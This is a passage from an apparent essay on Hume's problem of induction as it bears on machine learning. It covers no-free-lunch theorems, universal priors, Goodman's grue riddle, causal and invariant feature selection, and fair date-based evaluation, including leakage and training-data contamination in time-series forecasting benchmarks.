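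The rules do well on different histories, but each makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. The same is true of all 128 rules. To see why, take any rule and any pattern of right and wrong predictions, such as "right, wrong, right". Exactly one history produces that pattern. The rule determines the first prediction, so the pattern determines the first outcome. That outcome and the rule determine the second prediction, so the pattern determines the second outcome, and likewise for the third. The eight patterns therefore match the eight histories one to one. One pattern contains no errors, three contain one, three contain two, and one contains three. As a share of the three predictions, the average error of every rule is

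(1 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 8 = 1/2.

No rule does better than guessing, on average, and the argument works for any number of days.

Wolpert and Schaffer's original theorems concern classification. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and the training data include six of them. If there are two possible labels, there are four ways to label the other two kinds. Any classifier gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth.

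### What the average assumes

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, choosing the method that did best on held-out data is no more justified than choosing the one that did worst. But an average depends on how the histories are weighted, and this one gives each of the eight a probability of 1/8.

Those weights already rule out learning. If all histories have the same probability, then TTT and TTN are equally probable, so after two tasty breakfasts the chance of a third is exactly one half. A uniform distribution over histories is the distribution of independent tosses of a fair coin, which no method can predict. (Despite the shared word, this is the opposite of the uniform nature that Hume had in mind.) Someone who held this distribution before the chicken's life began would have put the probability of 100 meals in a row at about 1 in 10³⁰,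 and after seeing all 100 would still expect food the next day with probability one half.

Other weights give other results. Laplace's rule also starts from a uniform distribution, but over the proportion of white balls in the urn. This gives TTT and NNN a probability of 1/4 each and the other six histories 1/12 each. The repeating rule's average error is then 7/18, or 39%, and the reversing rule's is 11/18, or 61%. Both starting distributions treat all possibilities alike, but they give different errors because they divide the possibilities differently. For this reason, most philosophers and statisticians have given up on deriving a single correct starting distribution from ignorance alone.

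Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers a different distribution has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform distribution needs a justification just as much, and that Wolpert never gave one. This seems right, and it leaves the claim that all methods are equivalent without support. A weaker claim is still true, even if we assign no weights to the histories. It says that for every rule there is a history in which it does badly and some other rule does well. In the oatmeal example, every rule has a history in which it is always wrong, and the rule that makes the opposite prediction each time is then always right. So every method that works from data alone needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well.

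The success of some methods on many earlier problems cannot by itself supply the bias. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that the same counting argument applies to sequences of problems. If every sequence is possible and all are equally weighted, the solved problems carry no information about the next one.

The argument also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, with every possible function equally common. Each day brings one input, and the creatures that answer it wrongly die. After three days, all the survivors answer those three inputs correctly. On a new input on the fourth day, only 1 in 19 survives, the rate for random guessing. Selection leads to better predictions only if some functions were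 more common than others in the initial population.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald base their own defence of learning methods on what the methods take as input. A no-free-lunch theorem treats a method as a function of the data alone, but empirical risk minimization also needs a set of candidate functions, which they call a model and which someone has to choose for each problem. The bias is then an explicit input, so one can ask whether the method uses it well. The bound above shows that it does, because the method comes close to the best function in any given set, while a method that *maximized* the error on the training data would come close to the worst.

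A similar result holds for held-out data. Suppose a forecaster trains m algorithms on half of n examples and keeps the one that performs best on the other half. The expected risk of this choice exceeds that of the best algorithm by at most √(ln m / n), which is 2.6 percentage points for a thousand algorithms and 10,000 examples. Choosing the algorithm that performed worst has no such guarantee. Bayesian methods fit the same pattern, but they use a prior (a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data) instead of the set of functions. The philosopher Colin Howson therefore compares inductive reasoning to logic, which leads from premises to conclusions but does not supply the premises.

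The mail filter from the first section shows the limits of the guarantee. If the input records only whether a message has a link, there are four possible rules: mark linked messages as spam, mark unlinked ones, mark everything, or mark nothing. Their error rates on the training distribution are 20%, 80%, 40% and 60%, so the first rule minimizes training error and the second maximizes it. Suppose that spammers and legitimate senders then swap habits, so that 10% of linked messages and 70% of unlinked ones are spam. The first rule is now wrong on 80% of messages and the second on only 20%. Even the claim that a low training error is better than a high one therefore depends on the future resembling the past.

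Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. They defend the method for a learning problem that assumes i.i.d. data, and they say that one can extend this assumption to stationary data "but not much beyond". Their defence therefore gives no assurance about a world that changes after training. De Silva and colleagues' guarantee for prospective learning covers some changing worlds, but only if the actual change belongs to the family of processes chosen in advance.

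The choice of model also needs justification. This usually relies on earlier evidence, which rests on further assumptions that need justification in turn. These justifications soon fall outside machine learning, since a person's reasons for choosing a set of functions seldom come from a learning algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems do not deepen Hume's problem, but that fully justifying a model's predictions still depends on answering it. They add that deep learning is a harder case because it is difficult to separate the method from the model in a neural network, so the assumption that needs support may not be explicit anywhere.

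### Facts about the subject matter

Several philosophers reject the first step of Hume's argument, that all inferences from past to future share one principle. Elliott Sober, whose view Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarize, thinks Hume confused the claim that every such inference needs some assumption about the world with the claim that they all need the same one. The first claim may be true, but it doesn't imply the second, just as everyone's having a mother doesn't imply that one woman is everyone's mother. Samir Okasha similarly argues that there are no universal rules for getting from data to conclusions. John Norton's material theory of induction holds that facts about the subject matter, not a general schema, license each inference.

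This matches how people defend predictions in practice. A chemist who measures the boiling point of one pure sample expects the same result next year, because a pure substance has the same composition whatever the date. A shopkeeper who records one day's sales doesn't expect the same sales next year. Both have a single observation, but their expectations differ because of what they know about the subject.

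The main objection is that people learned these facts from experience too. The chemist's knowledge of pure substances rests on earlier experiments, which rested on earlier assumptions. Hume accused his opponents of circular reasoning, and the local view replaces the circle with a regress that has no obvious end. His argument also works without any general principle, since the next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction, whatever other loaves were like. Okasha finds the regress less troubling than one enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg, Grünwald and Sober doubt that this settles the matter, and Sober stresses that the local assumptions need justification as well. Marc Lange disputes the local view's description of science, citing historical cases in which researchers generalized successfully with very little background theory.

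The local view is therefore an incomplete answer to Hume. It is still the most informative of the replies for someone who has to use a model next year, because it replaces "the future will resemble the past" with a specific claim that can be checked. For example, a forecaster of electricity demand may be relying on the number of homes with solar panels staying roughly constant. The forecaster can look up that number and expect the model to fail if the number doubles. Facts about the subject can also give a reason to expect change. The chicken's own record contains no warning, but the records of earlier flocks would show that farmers feed chickens for a certain time and then kill them. However, this approach covers only the dependencies that someone has thought of.

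### A universal prior

A more ambitious reply is to find one bias that suits every problem. Ray Solomonoff proposed a candidate in 1964, now called Solomonoff induction. It is a Bayesian method whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. A program that is ℓ bits long has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, define the resulting probability of a sequence x as

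M(x) = sum of 2^−length(p) over the shortest-form programs p whose output begins with x,

where "shortest-form" means that cutting bits off the end of p would stop it from producing x. This is the chance of getting x by feeding a computer a program made of coin tosses. Simple patterns are more probable because short programs produce them.

The method's guarantee uses log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits. Suppose a predictor in the mixture has weight w and gives the sequence x a probability of ν(x). The mixture gives x a probability of at least w × ν(x), because the other terms can only add to it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w). If the predictor is a 50-bit program with weight 2^−50,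 the excess is at most 50 bits, even over a million predictions.

This argument does not require the data to be i.i.d. or stationary. If a program describes a pattern of change, such as a cycle or a trend, the universal predictor will eventually predict almost as well as that program. Rathmanner and Hutter reply to the no-free-lunch theorems on this basis. They consider it absurd to treat random data as just as likely as structured data, and they argue that a general preference for simple structure is enough for learning, even if the structure is not specified in advance.

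A change that nothing in the earlier data hints at is harder to predict. After a run of n identical outcomes, the universal predictor gives a break a probability of roughly 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. This probability is slightly higher after 1,000,000 outcomes than after 982,093, because the first number is easier to describe. Both values are tiny, and the probability generally shrinks towards zero as the run continues. The universal predictor would therefore, like the chicken, be confident that the feeding will continue. If it gave the killing a probability of 1/1000, its loss that day would be about 10 bits. That is trivial over a long sequence, but the chicken's sequence ends that day, and a bound on total loss is of little use when one error is fatal.

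Ebtekar and colleagues describe how the predictor can stay more cautious by treating the old data as reference material and restarting from the prior at deployment. The probability it gives to a change then never falls below a fixed positive level, however long the earlier run was. But the bound on its total loss grows with the number of restarts.

Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on errors after date n. Its main term is the length of the shortest program that describes the true process, given the first n observations. Suppose the data consist of one picture, with a complexity of a million bits, repeated forever. Before the first observation, the bound on total error is of the order of a million. After one copy, the remaining error is very small, because "repeat that" is a short description. If the process is about to switch to something unrelated, the past data shorten the description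 very little and the bound stays high. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the bound accounts for Hume's principle instead of assuming it. This is fair, but the main term depends on the future, so nobody can calculate it at date n. The bound limits the error that a given change can cause, but it can't be used to predict whether a change is coming.

### Whether the prior has support

Critics usually object that the universal prior needs as much support as Hume's principle did. In its defense, Rathmanner and Hutter point to evidence of structure everywhere, from the arrangement of petals to the success of image compression. These are past observations, so using them to support a bias about the future is the circular reasoning Hume identified.

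"Simple" also has no fixed meaning, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, translating a program from one to the other adds at most a constant length, so the choice of language makes little difference in the long run, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that for any particular finite sequence, two languages can give completely different probabilities.

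Ebtekar and colleagues agree that absolute simplicity is the wrong basis and use accessibility instead. Information is accessible if a short instruction can retrieve it from what the predictor already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short download command retrieves it for anyone with an internet connection, and the title alone is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. Their predictor favours programs that are short to specify given all the information available at the time. They prove that a rival can have a lower total log loss only to the extent that its code contains unavailable information about the data, give or take a constant. They also prove that no short procedure can be relied on to create such information. For example, a rival containing next year's share prices would predict them much better, but nobody can write that program this year because the prices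 are not yet available.

The new defence relies on the claim that forecasters can only use methods within their reach, rather than on the earlier claim that the world is simple. This makes it a better argument, and it resembles a line of thought that goes back to Hans Reichenbach. But it supports only the conclusion that no available method would do much better, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may still be inaccurate. If the world changes in a way that no available information reveals, the predictor fails along with every realistic alternative.

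The theorem applies to log loss but fails for 0–1 loss, where the predictor must commit to one answer. And no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because working out all the probabilities would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no predictor a computer can run learns every sequence a computer can generate. For any such predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing an outcome to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, although another program could predict it perfectly.

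So no method that people can run has the universal guarantee. Some researchers hope that neural networks come close to it anyway. For example, Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that networks with random parameters tend to compute functions with short descriptions. Sterkenburg considers this an interesting finding about one particular bias, but sees little value in calling that bias an approximation to a universal one, since any runnable method approximates Solomonoff induction for some choice of language. He recommends asking which kinds of data suit the bias.

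The ideal predictor is perhaps most useful for diagnosing failures. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If an ideal predictor with the same training data would make the same mistake, a better algorithm will not help, and the remedy is different data or more background information. The same test applies to a model that fails after a change. For the mail filter trained on shuffled messages, a method that used the dates could have found the drift. But a run of a million zeros contains no evidence that the next digit will be a one, so a better algorithm would not help there.

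## Which regularities to carry forward

The future never resembles the past in every respect, so even someone who accepts that it will resemble the past has to decide in which respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect the same of the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that even with a guarantee that induction works, people would still have to work out how to do it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in the 1940s and 1950s, and called it the "new riddle of induction".

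### Green and grue

Suppose a gemologist has examined many emeralds, all of them green. Let t be a date in the future, such as 1 January 2030. Goodman introduced the word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines as follows. An object is grue if either

- someone examines it before t and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is green and was examined before t, so every one is also grue. The notebook therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for any emerald first examined after t, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

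An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue, although Corfield (2009) points out in *Projection and Projectability* that people often think it does. A green emerald first examined in 2029 is still both green and grue in 2031, because the definition links an object's colour to the date when someone first examines it.

An obvious objection is that "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition includes a date. Goodman responded by introducing "bleen", for objects that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise.

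| | Green object | Blue object |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before t | bleen | grue |

English speakers need the date t to define "grue", but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need it to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". So the form of the definitions is no reason to treat "green" as the basic term.

Measuring simplicity by program length has the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the problems for Solomonoff induction, because the grue hypothesis is simpler in a language with words for grue and bleen. In the extreme case, as Scorzato (2025) describes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, anyone can gather all of a theory's assumptions into one symbol, Ξ, and write the whole theory as Ξ = 0.

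Scorzato's solution is to count only formulations whose basic quantities people can measure directly, with a result of the form "value ± error". Most theories written as Ξ = 0 fail this test because nobody can measure Ξ this way. Scorzato offers the rule as a description of how scientists choose between theories, and does not claim it makes their predictions likely to come true. He also notes that no solution to the riddle is widely accepted.

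### Goodman's answer and its critics

Goodman's own answer relies on how people have used words in the past. They have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses have the same record, the one with the better-entrenched terms overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible, meaning fit to extend to new cases, if some evidence supports it, none contradicts it, some cases remain unexamined, and better-entrenched hypotheses override all its rivals.

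A prediction can be true even when its terms are artificial. Corfield defines an "emeraphire" as something that is an emerald if someone observes it before t, and a sapphire otherwise. If emeralds stay green and sapphires stay blue, "all emeraphires are grue" is true.

Dorst (2014) argues in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that facts about entrenchment are no easier to establish than facts about which classes matter in nature. All past uses of the word "green" came before t, so they fit the hypothesis that speakers meant grue all along. Entrenchment also can't be used to judge new variables. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses features that neural networks use to make predictions but that people cannot understand. These features have no history in human language, so entrenchment can't show whether they are safe to project.

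Corfield thinks the case of emeralds depends on more than vocabulary. People know enough about minerals and light to see no way the date of first examination could affect an emerald's colour. *The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) similarly argues that something would have to cause the difference. This is the most useful reply for a forecaster, but it relies on facts about the subject matter, so it faces the regress described in the previous section.

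### Two predictors that agree until the cutoff

The riddle carries over directly to machine learning. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a version with two inputs: the time, and e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. If all the training data come from before a cutoff T, two predictors fit them perfectly:

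- the green predictor outputs e at every date;
- the grue predictor outputs e before T and 1 − e from T onwards.

Held-out data from before T, whether a random sample or the latest year on record, cannot separate these two predictors, because they give the same output on every such example. After T, their outputs differ on every example.

The choice between them therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias. Deng and Varzi (2019) observe in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* that learning theory usually relies on Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits, and warn that this hypothesis can be wrong. For example, a program that sends police to places with many past arrests will produce more arrests there. The data then fit the simple hypothesis that those places have more crime, and the program's effect on its own data goes unnoticed.

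Aaronson and colleagues define simplicity as dependence on few features. The green predictor uses one feature and the grue predictor uses two, so the learner should choose green. They also prove a theorem about this preference. Let f be the true rule and h a learned rule, each of which uses at most k of the n available features. With on the order of

(d + k log n) / ε

training examples, up to logarithmic factors, every such h that fits them all has an error of at most ε with high probability. Here d measures how flexible the rules are. The result holds on any test distribution in which the features that f or h uses have the same joint distribution as in training, whatever happens to the other features.

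The condition has to include the features that h uses. Suppose the true rule copies x₁, and x₂ is always 0 in training. A rule that copies x₁ when x₂ = 0 and reverses it when x₂ = 1 fits the training data perfectly, but it is always wrong if x₂ is always 1 in testing.

The date can never meet this condition, because future dates do not occur in the training data. The theorem therefore covers future data only if neither the learned rule nor the true rule depends on the date, and past data cannot show that the true rule is independent of it. The preference for few features also depends on which features the learner receives. If the second input recorded whether a gem is an emeraphire, the grue predictor would need only that input, while the green predictor would also need the date. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that depend on a few linear combinations of features, but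 the extension does not cover this recoding, which is not linear. They assume that the world comes with distinguished features, so Goodman's question remains open for the choice of features.

The preference can still help in practice. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on 2024 census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on data from Texas. A model that used about 102 of 711 columns had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. A model that used about 702 columns scored almost the same in California, at 87.6%, but only 77.3% in Texas. Because the shift was between places, this is only indirect evidence about changes over time.

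### Shift depends on the choice of variables

Corfield connects Goodman's riddle to distribution shift through the choice of inputs. Suppose a program recognizes handwritten digits, and the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images but only 20% of the test images, which is a covariate shift. If the pixel has no bearing on which digit the image shows, dropping it from the inputs removes the shift.

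Adding an input can also create a shift. If the date is an input, the training data have only past dates and the model is used only on later ones, so all prediction of the future is covariate shift. Classifying it this way does not make the problem easier, because the training data still contain no examples from the later dates.

Removing inputs can also go too far, since mapping every input to a single point would remove all covariate shift but also all the information. Corfield therefore asks that the chosen variables have similar distributions in training and in use, and that examples with similar values of those variables have similar outputs.

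Corfield's leaf example shows why dropping the date is sometimes wrong. Someone who observes leaves in May, June and July has good evidence for "all leaves observed this year are green", but should not expect it to hold in November. For leaves, a grue-like word that switches from green to red at the right date would give better predictions than "green". The three months of observations look just like the gemologist's notebook, so only knowledge of leaves and emeralds can justify treating them differently.

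That knowledge also suggests which variables to use. The calendar month works if the data include earlier autumns. Day length may work better, since it is closer to what makes leaves change colour and lets the model transfer between places with different seasons. In New York, days last about 14 to 15 hours from May to July and about 10 in November, so a forecaster with only the summer data could at least see that November is outside the training range.

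### Three ways to choose

A forecaster can drop variables tied to a particular period, such as the name of a current product in a mail filter. This assumes that their connection with the output will end and that the remaining variables are informative enough. Dropping them can greatly reduce accuracy because, in some data, the most discriminative features also lose their predictive value fastest.

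Another option is to prefer causes of the outcome to its symptoms. Corfield contrasts the regularity that all the coins in his pocket are silver, which he could easily break by adding a copper one, with the regularity that all emeralds are green, which he can't break. Preferring causes assumes that they keep producing the outcome in the same way and that the data include the causes that matter. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses skin cancer as an example. A model based only on causes, such as sun exposure, can keep working on patients with different skin tones. A model that uses a symptom may fail if the symptom looks different on those patients, but a symptom that looks the same on everyone would improve the predictions.

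Leaving out symptoms can increase a model's error. Suppose two outcomes are equally common, a cause matches the outcome in 80% of cases, and a symptom that depends only on the outcome matches it in 95%. The best rule using both inputs follows the symptom whenever they disagree, so its error is 5%, compared with 20% for the cause alone. If the symptom's match rate later falls to 85%, the same rule has an error of 15%, still lower than the cause alone. It does worse than the cause alone only if the symptom's match rate falls below 80%.

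Invariant prediction is a third option, and it does not require knowing the causes. The forecaster divides past data into environments, such as years, and looks for features whose relation to the output is the same in all of them. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) describes a version that favors a low average loss and a low variance of the loss across environments. Invariant risk minimization (2019) instead learns a representation of the data for which the same predictor is best in every environment.

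Invariant prediction assumes that past environments varied enough to expose unstable relations, and that a relation that held in all of them will hold after the next change. The hypothesis that all emeralds are grue (green if first examined before the cutoff, blue otherwise) passes this test, because every emerald examined in past years was grue. The method can reject only relations that failed before the cutoff. If a relation has changed steadily, a forecaster may do better to extrapolate the change than to discard the feature.

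### Tests of causal and invariant features

The largest comparison, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), covered 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, models with all available features were more accurate than models with only causal features, both in the original domain and in the new one. Using only causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. Recent causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

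*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes the interpretation. Several causal features in these data had an unstable relation to the outcome, while some non-causal features had a stable one, so the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who has to choose features before knowing which relations will hold.

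Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariance methods often do worse than ordinary training: the available data usually cannot identify the invariant features, and those features may predict poorly on their own. A few labelled examples from the new period can help. If causal knowledge narrows the choice to N sets of features, and n labelled examples are available, an algorithm can reliably gain from the choice only if the best set's risk is lower than the others' by a margin of at least roughly (log N)/n. In the linear models they study, causal knowledge helps most after large shifts, because these produce large margins.

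Some experiments favour causal features. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports that removing non-causal features when the model is used improved performance by 4% on birdsong recordings and 15% on online comments. The method finds the non-causal features by altering each input in ways that should leave its causal features intact. People know many such alterations for photographs, but there is no comparable way to turn this year's data into next year's.

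Fewer tests use later data. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that uses causal guidance to build new features. CAFE and a rival feature-building program were trained on US census data from 2014 and tested on data from 2018, and CAFE's score fell less. On the income task, the rival's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.757 to 0.371. A drop this large suggests that the rival's features were unusually fragile, so the comparison is weak evidence that causal guidance works better than careful ordinary training.

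*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports another test by date, in which performance collapsed on later data. Adding inputs that identified each example's context left the scores unchanged to three decimal places, and standardizing the features made almost no difference. The model did worse where the correlations between features and labels had changed more, so checking those correlations across past periods may at least give a warning.

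Good training may matter more than any special method. According to *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), earlier work found that standard decision-tree methods remain competitive on later data when trained with a refined procedure. On this evidence, the sensible default is to train a model well on all the features and drop a predictive one only when there is a specific reason to expect a large change.

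### The human inference behind the model

Whichever features a forecaster chooses, someone has to infer that they will keep working. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, separate this human inference from the one the model makes. The model generalizes from training examples to new examples, while its users generalize from the test data to deployment conditions. The model's test accuracy carries over to deployment only if the human inference is correct.

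Each training method requires people to infer something different about future data. Empirical risk minimization requires the next environment to have the same distribution as the last. Invariant risk minimization allows the distribution to change, but requires the chosen relation to hold in environments that nobody has observed. The paper that introduced invariant risk minimization defends this requirement by arguing that the relation is causal. Spelda and Stritecky reply that this does not justify the inference, because Hume's argument also applies to causal relations, since the evidence for them comes from the past too.

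The human inference also rests on much less data than the model's. Ten million messages collected over ten years contain only nine year-to-year changes. If a filter's chosen features survived all nine, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, that they will survive another, and even that estimate assumes the yearly changes are exchangeable.

Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people cannot show that their choice of model will be reliable, only that it is the best one given the record so far. They recommend keeping public records of how methods perform and giving more weight to methods that have done well. The records have to include results from actual use, which arrive late, so a method can keep its good record for some time after it stops working.

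## Splitting data by date for a fair test

A fair test on historical data puts the forecaster back at a date in the past, with only the information available then:

1. Choose a prediction date.
2. Rebuild each input from the records that existed on that date.
3. Leave out examples whose outcomes nobody knew yet. This puts a gap between the training data and the test data.
4. Train the model on what remains, and choose its settings without using any later data.
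5. Test it on examples from after the prediction date.
6. Move the date forward and repeat.

In rolling-origin or walk-forward evaluation, forecasters repeat the test from several prediction dates, because a single date might fall just before an unusual month. The number of dates depends on how much data and computing time they have. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 forecasting tasks, uses up to 20 prediction dates for datasets with fewer than ten series, but only one for datasets with more than 2,000.

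### A loan example

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether a borrower will default within 90 days of taking out a loan. On 1 July the lender knows the final outcome of every loan made by 2 April, so a model trained that day can use loans only up to 2 April. The model then scores July's applications, and the last of their outcomes is known on 29 October. These test loans are three to four months newer than the newest training loan.

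This gap is easy to forget in a historical test because the file now contains the outcomes of the May and June loans. Training on them would test a model that nobody could have built on 1 July.

Adding the newer loans that had already defaulted by 1 July would distort the training data, even though their outcomes were known, because the newer loans that had not defaulted would be left out. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a month, 6% of them default, and the defaults occur evenly over the 90 days. Three months of older loans contain 180 defaults out of 3,000. The next three months of loans will also produce 180 defaults, about half of them by 1 July. Adding those 90 loans raises the default rate in the training data from 6% to 8.7% (270 out of 3,090).

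The inputs must also be limited to what was known at the time of the prediction. A borrower's credit file today may include missed payments from after the application, and a branch's past default rate must leave out loans that were still open at that time. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates this check for a live forecasting benchmark with a filter that drops any observation not yet available when the forecast was due.

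### Expanding and sliding windows

When the prediction date moves forward by s steps, the training window can either expand or slide. In *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026), an expanding window grows from [0, w] to [0, w + s], while a sliding window keeps its length and moves from [0, w] to [s, w + s]. Either can leave a gap between the training and test data. For example, *Personalized Online Machine Learning* (2021) illustrates a sliding window with 15 training points, a gap of 5 and a test block of 10, all of which then move forward by 10.

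In the mail filter example, suppose 90% of messages with links were spam during the first 12 months and 40% were afterward, with the same number of these messages each month. Marking them all as spam remains the best single rule for the training data until the first 12 months make up less than 20% of the window. At 20%, the spam share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. Reaching that point takes 48 months with an expanding window and about ten with a 12-month sliding window.

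A model recovers faster with a sliding window, but it trains on less data and loses patterns that recur at intervals longer than the window. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer expanding windows, especially for short series. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes a compromise for short series in which the window expands at first and slides later. With any of these windows, the test should follow the retraining schedule that the forecaster plans to use, because the score depends on the schedule as well as the model.

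### How leakage gets in

Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that would not have been available at the date of the prediction. It occurs even in the benchmark datasets researchers use to compare methods. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets from benchmarks for models that predict from tables and found leaks in 11. Another 53 might contain changes over time, but only 15 came with the timestamps needed to split them by date.

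A random split can let a model use data from after the time it is predicting. One of the 11 datasets records the demand for shared bicycles in 2011 and 2012, along with the weather and the date. After a random split, a model can predict demand at noon on a given day partly from the demand at 11 and at 1, but in real use the demand at 1 would not be known yet. A sign of this problem is that the score falls when the test set moves to later dates, although real drift can cause the same fall.

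Near-duplicate rows can also make a random split unfair. A dataset for predicting the number of comments on Facebook posts contains the same items at several points in time, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Rubachev and colleagues note that TabR, a model that looks up similar training rows, made extreme gains by exploiting this. When a method of that kind suddenly shows a large advantage, that is a reason to search for duplicates. Splitting by date does not always fix the problem, because an item can reappear after the split date.

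Preprocessing can leak information about the test period even if the split is correct. Min-max scaling, for example, maps the lowest value of a series to 0 and the highest to 1. If these limits come from all dates, a series that peaks at 0.7 in the training period must reach 1 later. Computing the limits from the training period alone and applying them unchanged to the test period prevents this leak.

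Researchers can catch many leakage errors by deleting all data from after the prediction date, rebuilding the training inputs, and comparing them with the originals. If the two versions differ, the originals used data from after that date.

Splitting by date can fail when records are revised, because a corrected figure usually keeps its old date. A statistical office might publish growth of 0.2% for a quarter and revise it to 0.6% a year later. A test that uses 0.6% gives the model a number that no forecaster had at the time. This leak shows up when someone compares the current file with an archived copy, or when live results fall short of those on historical data. Preventing it requires storing every version of a record with its publication date.

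### Forecasting models that already know the test period

Time-series foundation models are large models that learn from many series and forecast new ones without further training. Splitting a series by date doesn't guarantee a fair test of such a model, because its developers may have trained it on the later part of the series.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 of these models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Overlaps are hard to spot because the same dataset can go by several names. For example, one set of electricity records circulates as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL". *It's TIME* (2026) adds that contamination is harder to notice in series of numbers than in text, because numbers have no obvious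 meaning.

Benchmarks depend on developers to report overlap between their models' training data and the test tasks. In fev-bench, the reported overlap is 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2, which some of the benchmark's creators also helped build. Shchur and colleagues replace a model's scores on the affected tasks with those of an older model that had no overlap. This removes the benefit of reported leaks, but unnoticed leaks can still inflate a model's scores.

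A model can also benefit from training on other series that cover the test period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which the training data excluded the metro series. When the bus, road and train series stopped at the start of the test period, the average error on metro ridership was 439. When they continued through the test period, the error fell by 43%, to 248.

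Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the target, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a case where only a few were. They trained a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the American S&P 500, and then had it forecast the S&P 500 for 2020. In one version the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through the COVID-19 crash, overlapping the test period. Up to 1 May, the average error was about 217 without the overlap and 190 with it, and the overlap helped in eight of ten runs. After that, the two versions did equally well. This is only one event, but it shows that 7 related series out of 484 can be enough to leak information about a shock into training.

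Meyer and colleagues conclude that every test observation should be later than the newest training data of any model in the comparison. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) also favours splitting by time over looking for unused datasets, which are scarce and no longer unused once someone trains on them. *TS-Arena* (2025) goes further and requires forecasters to submit predictions before the true values exist. This delays the results, since a forecast for next quarter cannot be scored until that quarter is over.

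Wen and colleagues report that model rankings on 17 live datasets differed dramatically from those on static benchmarks. The live datasets also differ from those in the older benchmarks, so leakage may not be the whole explanation.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested 13 forecasting methods on data from January 2026 onwards. Every pretrained model in the comparison was released before then, so none could have trained on the test data. Pretrained models won in five of seven groups of series. On Danish electricity data, Theta, a simple statistical method, ranked first, though several pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from repeating the previous week's values.

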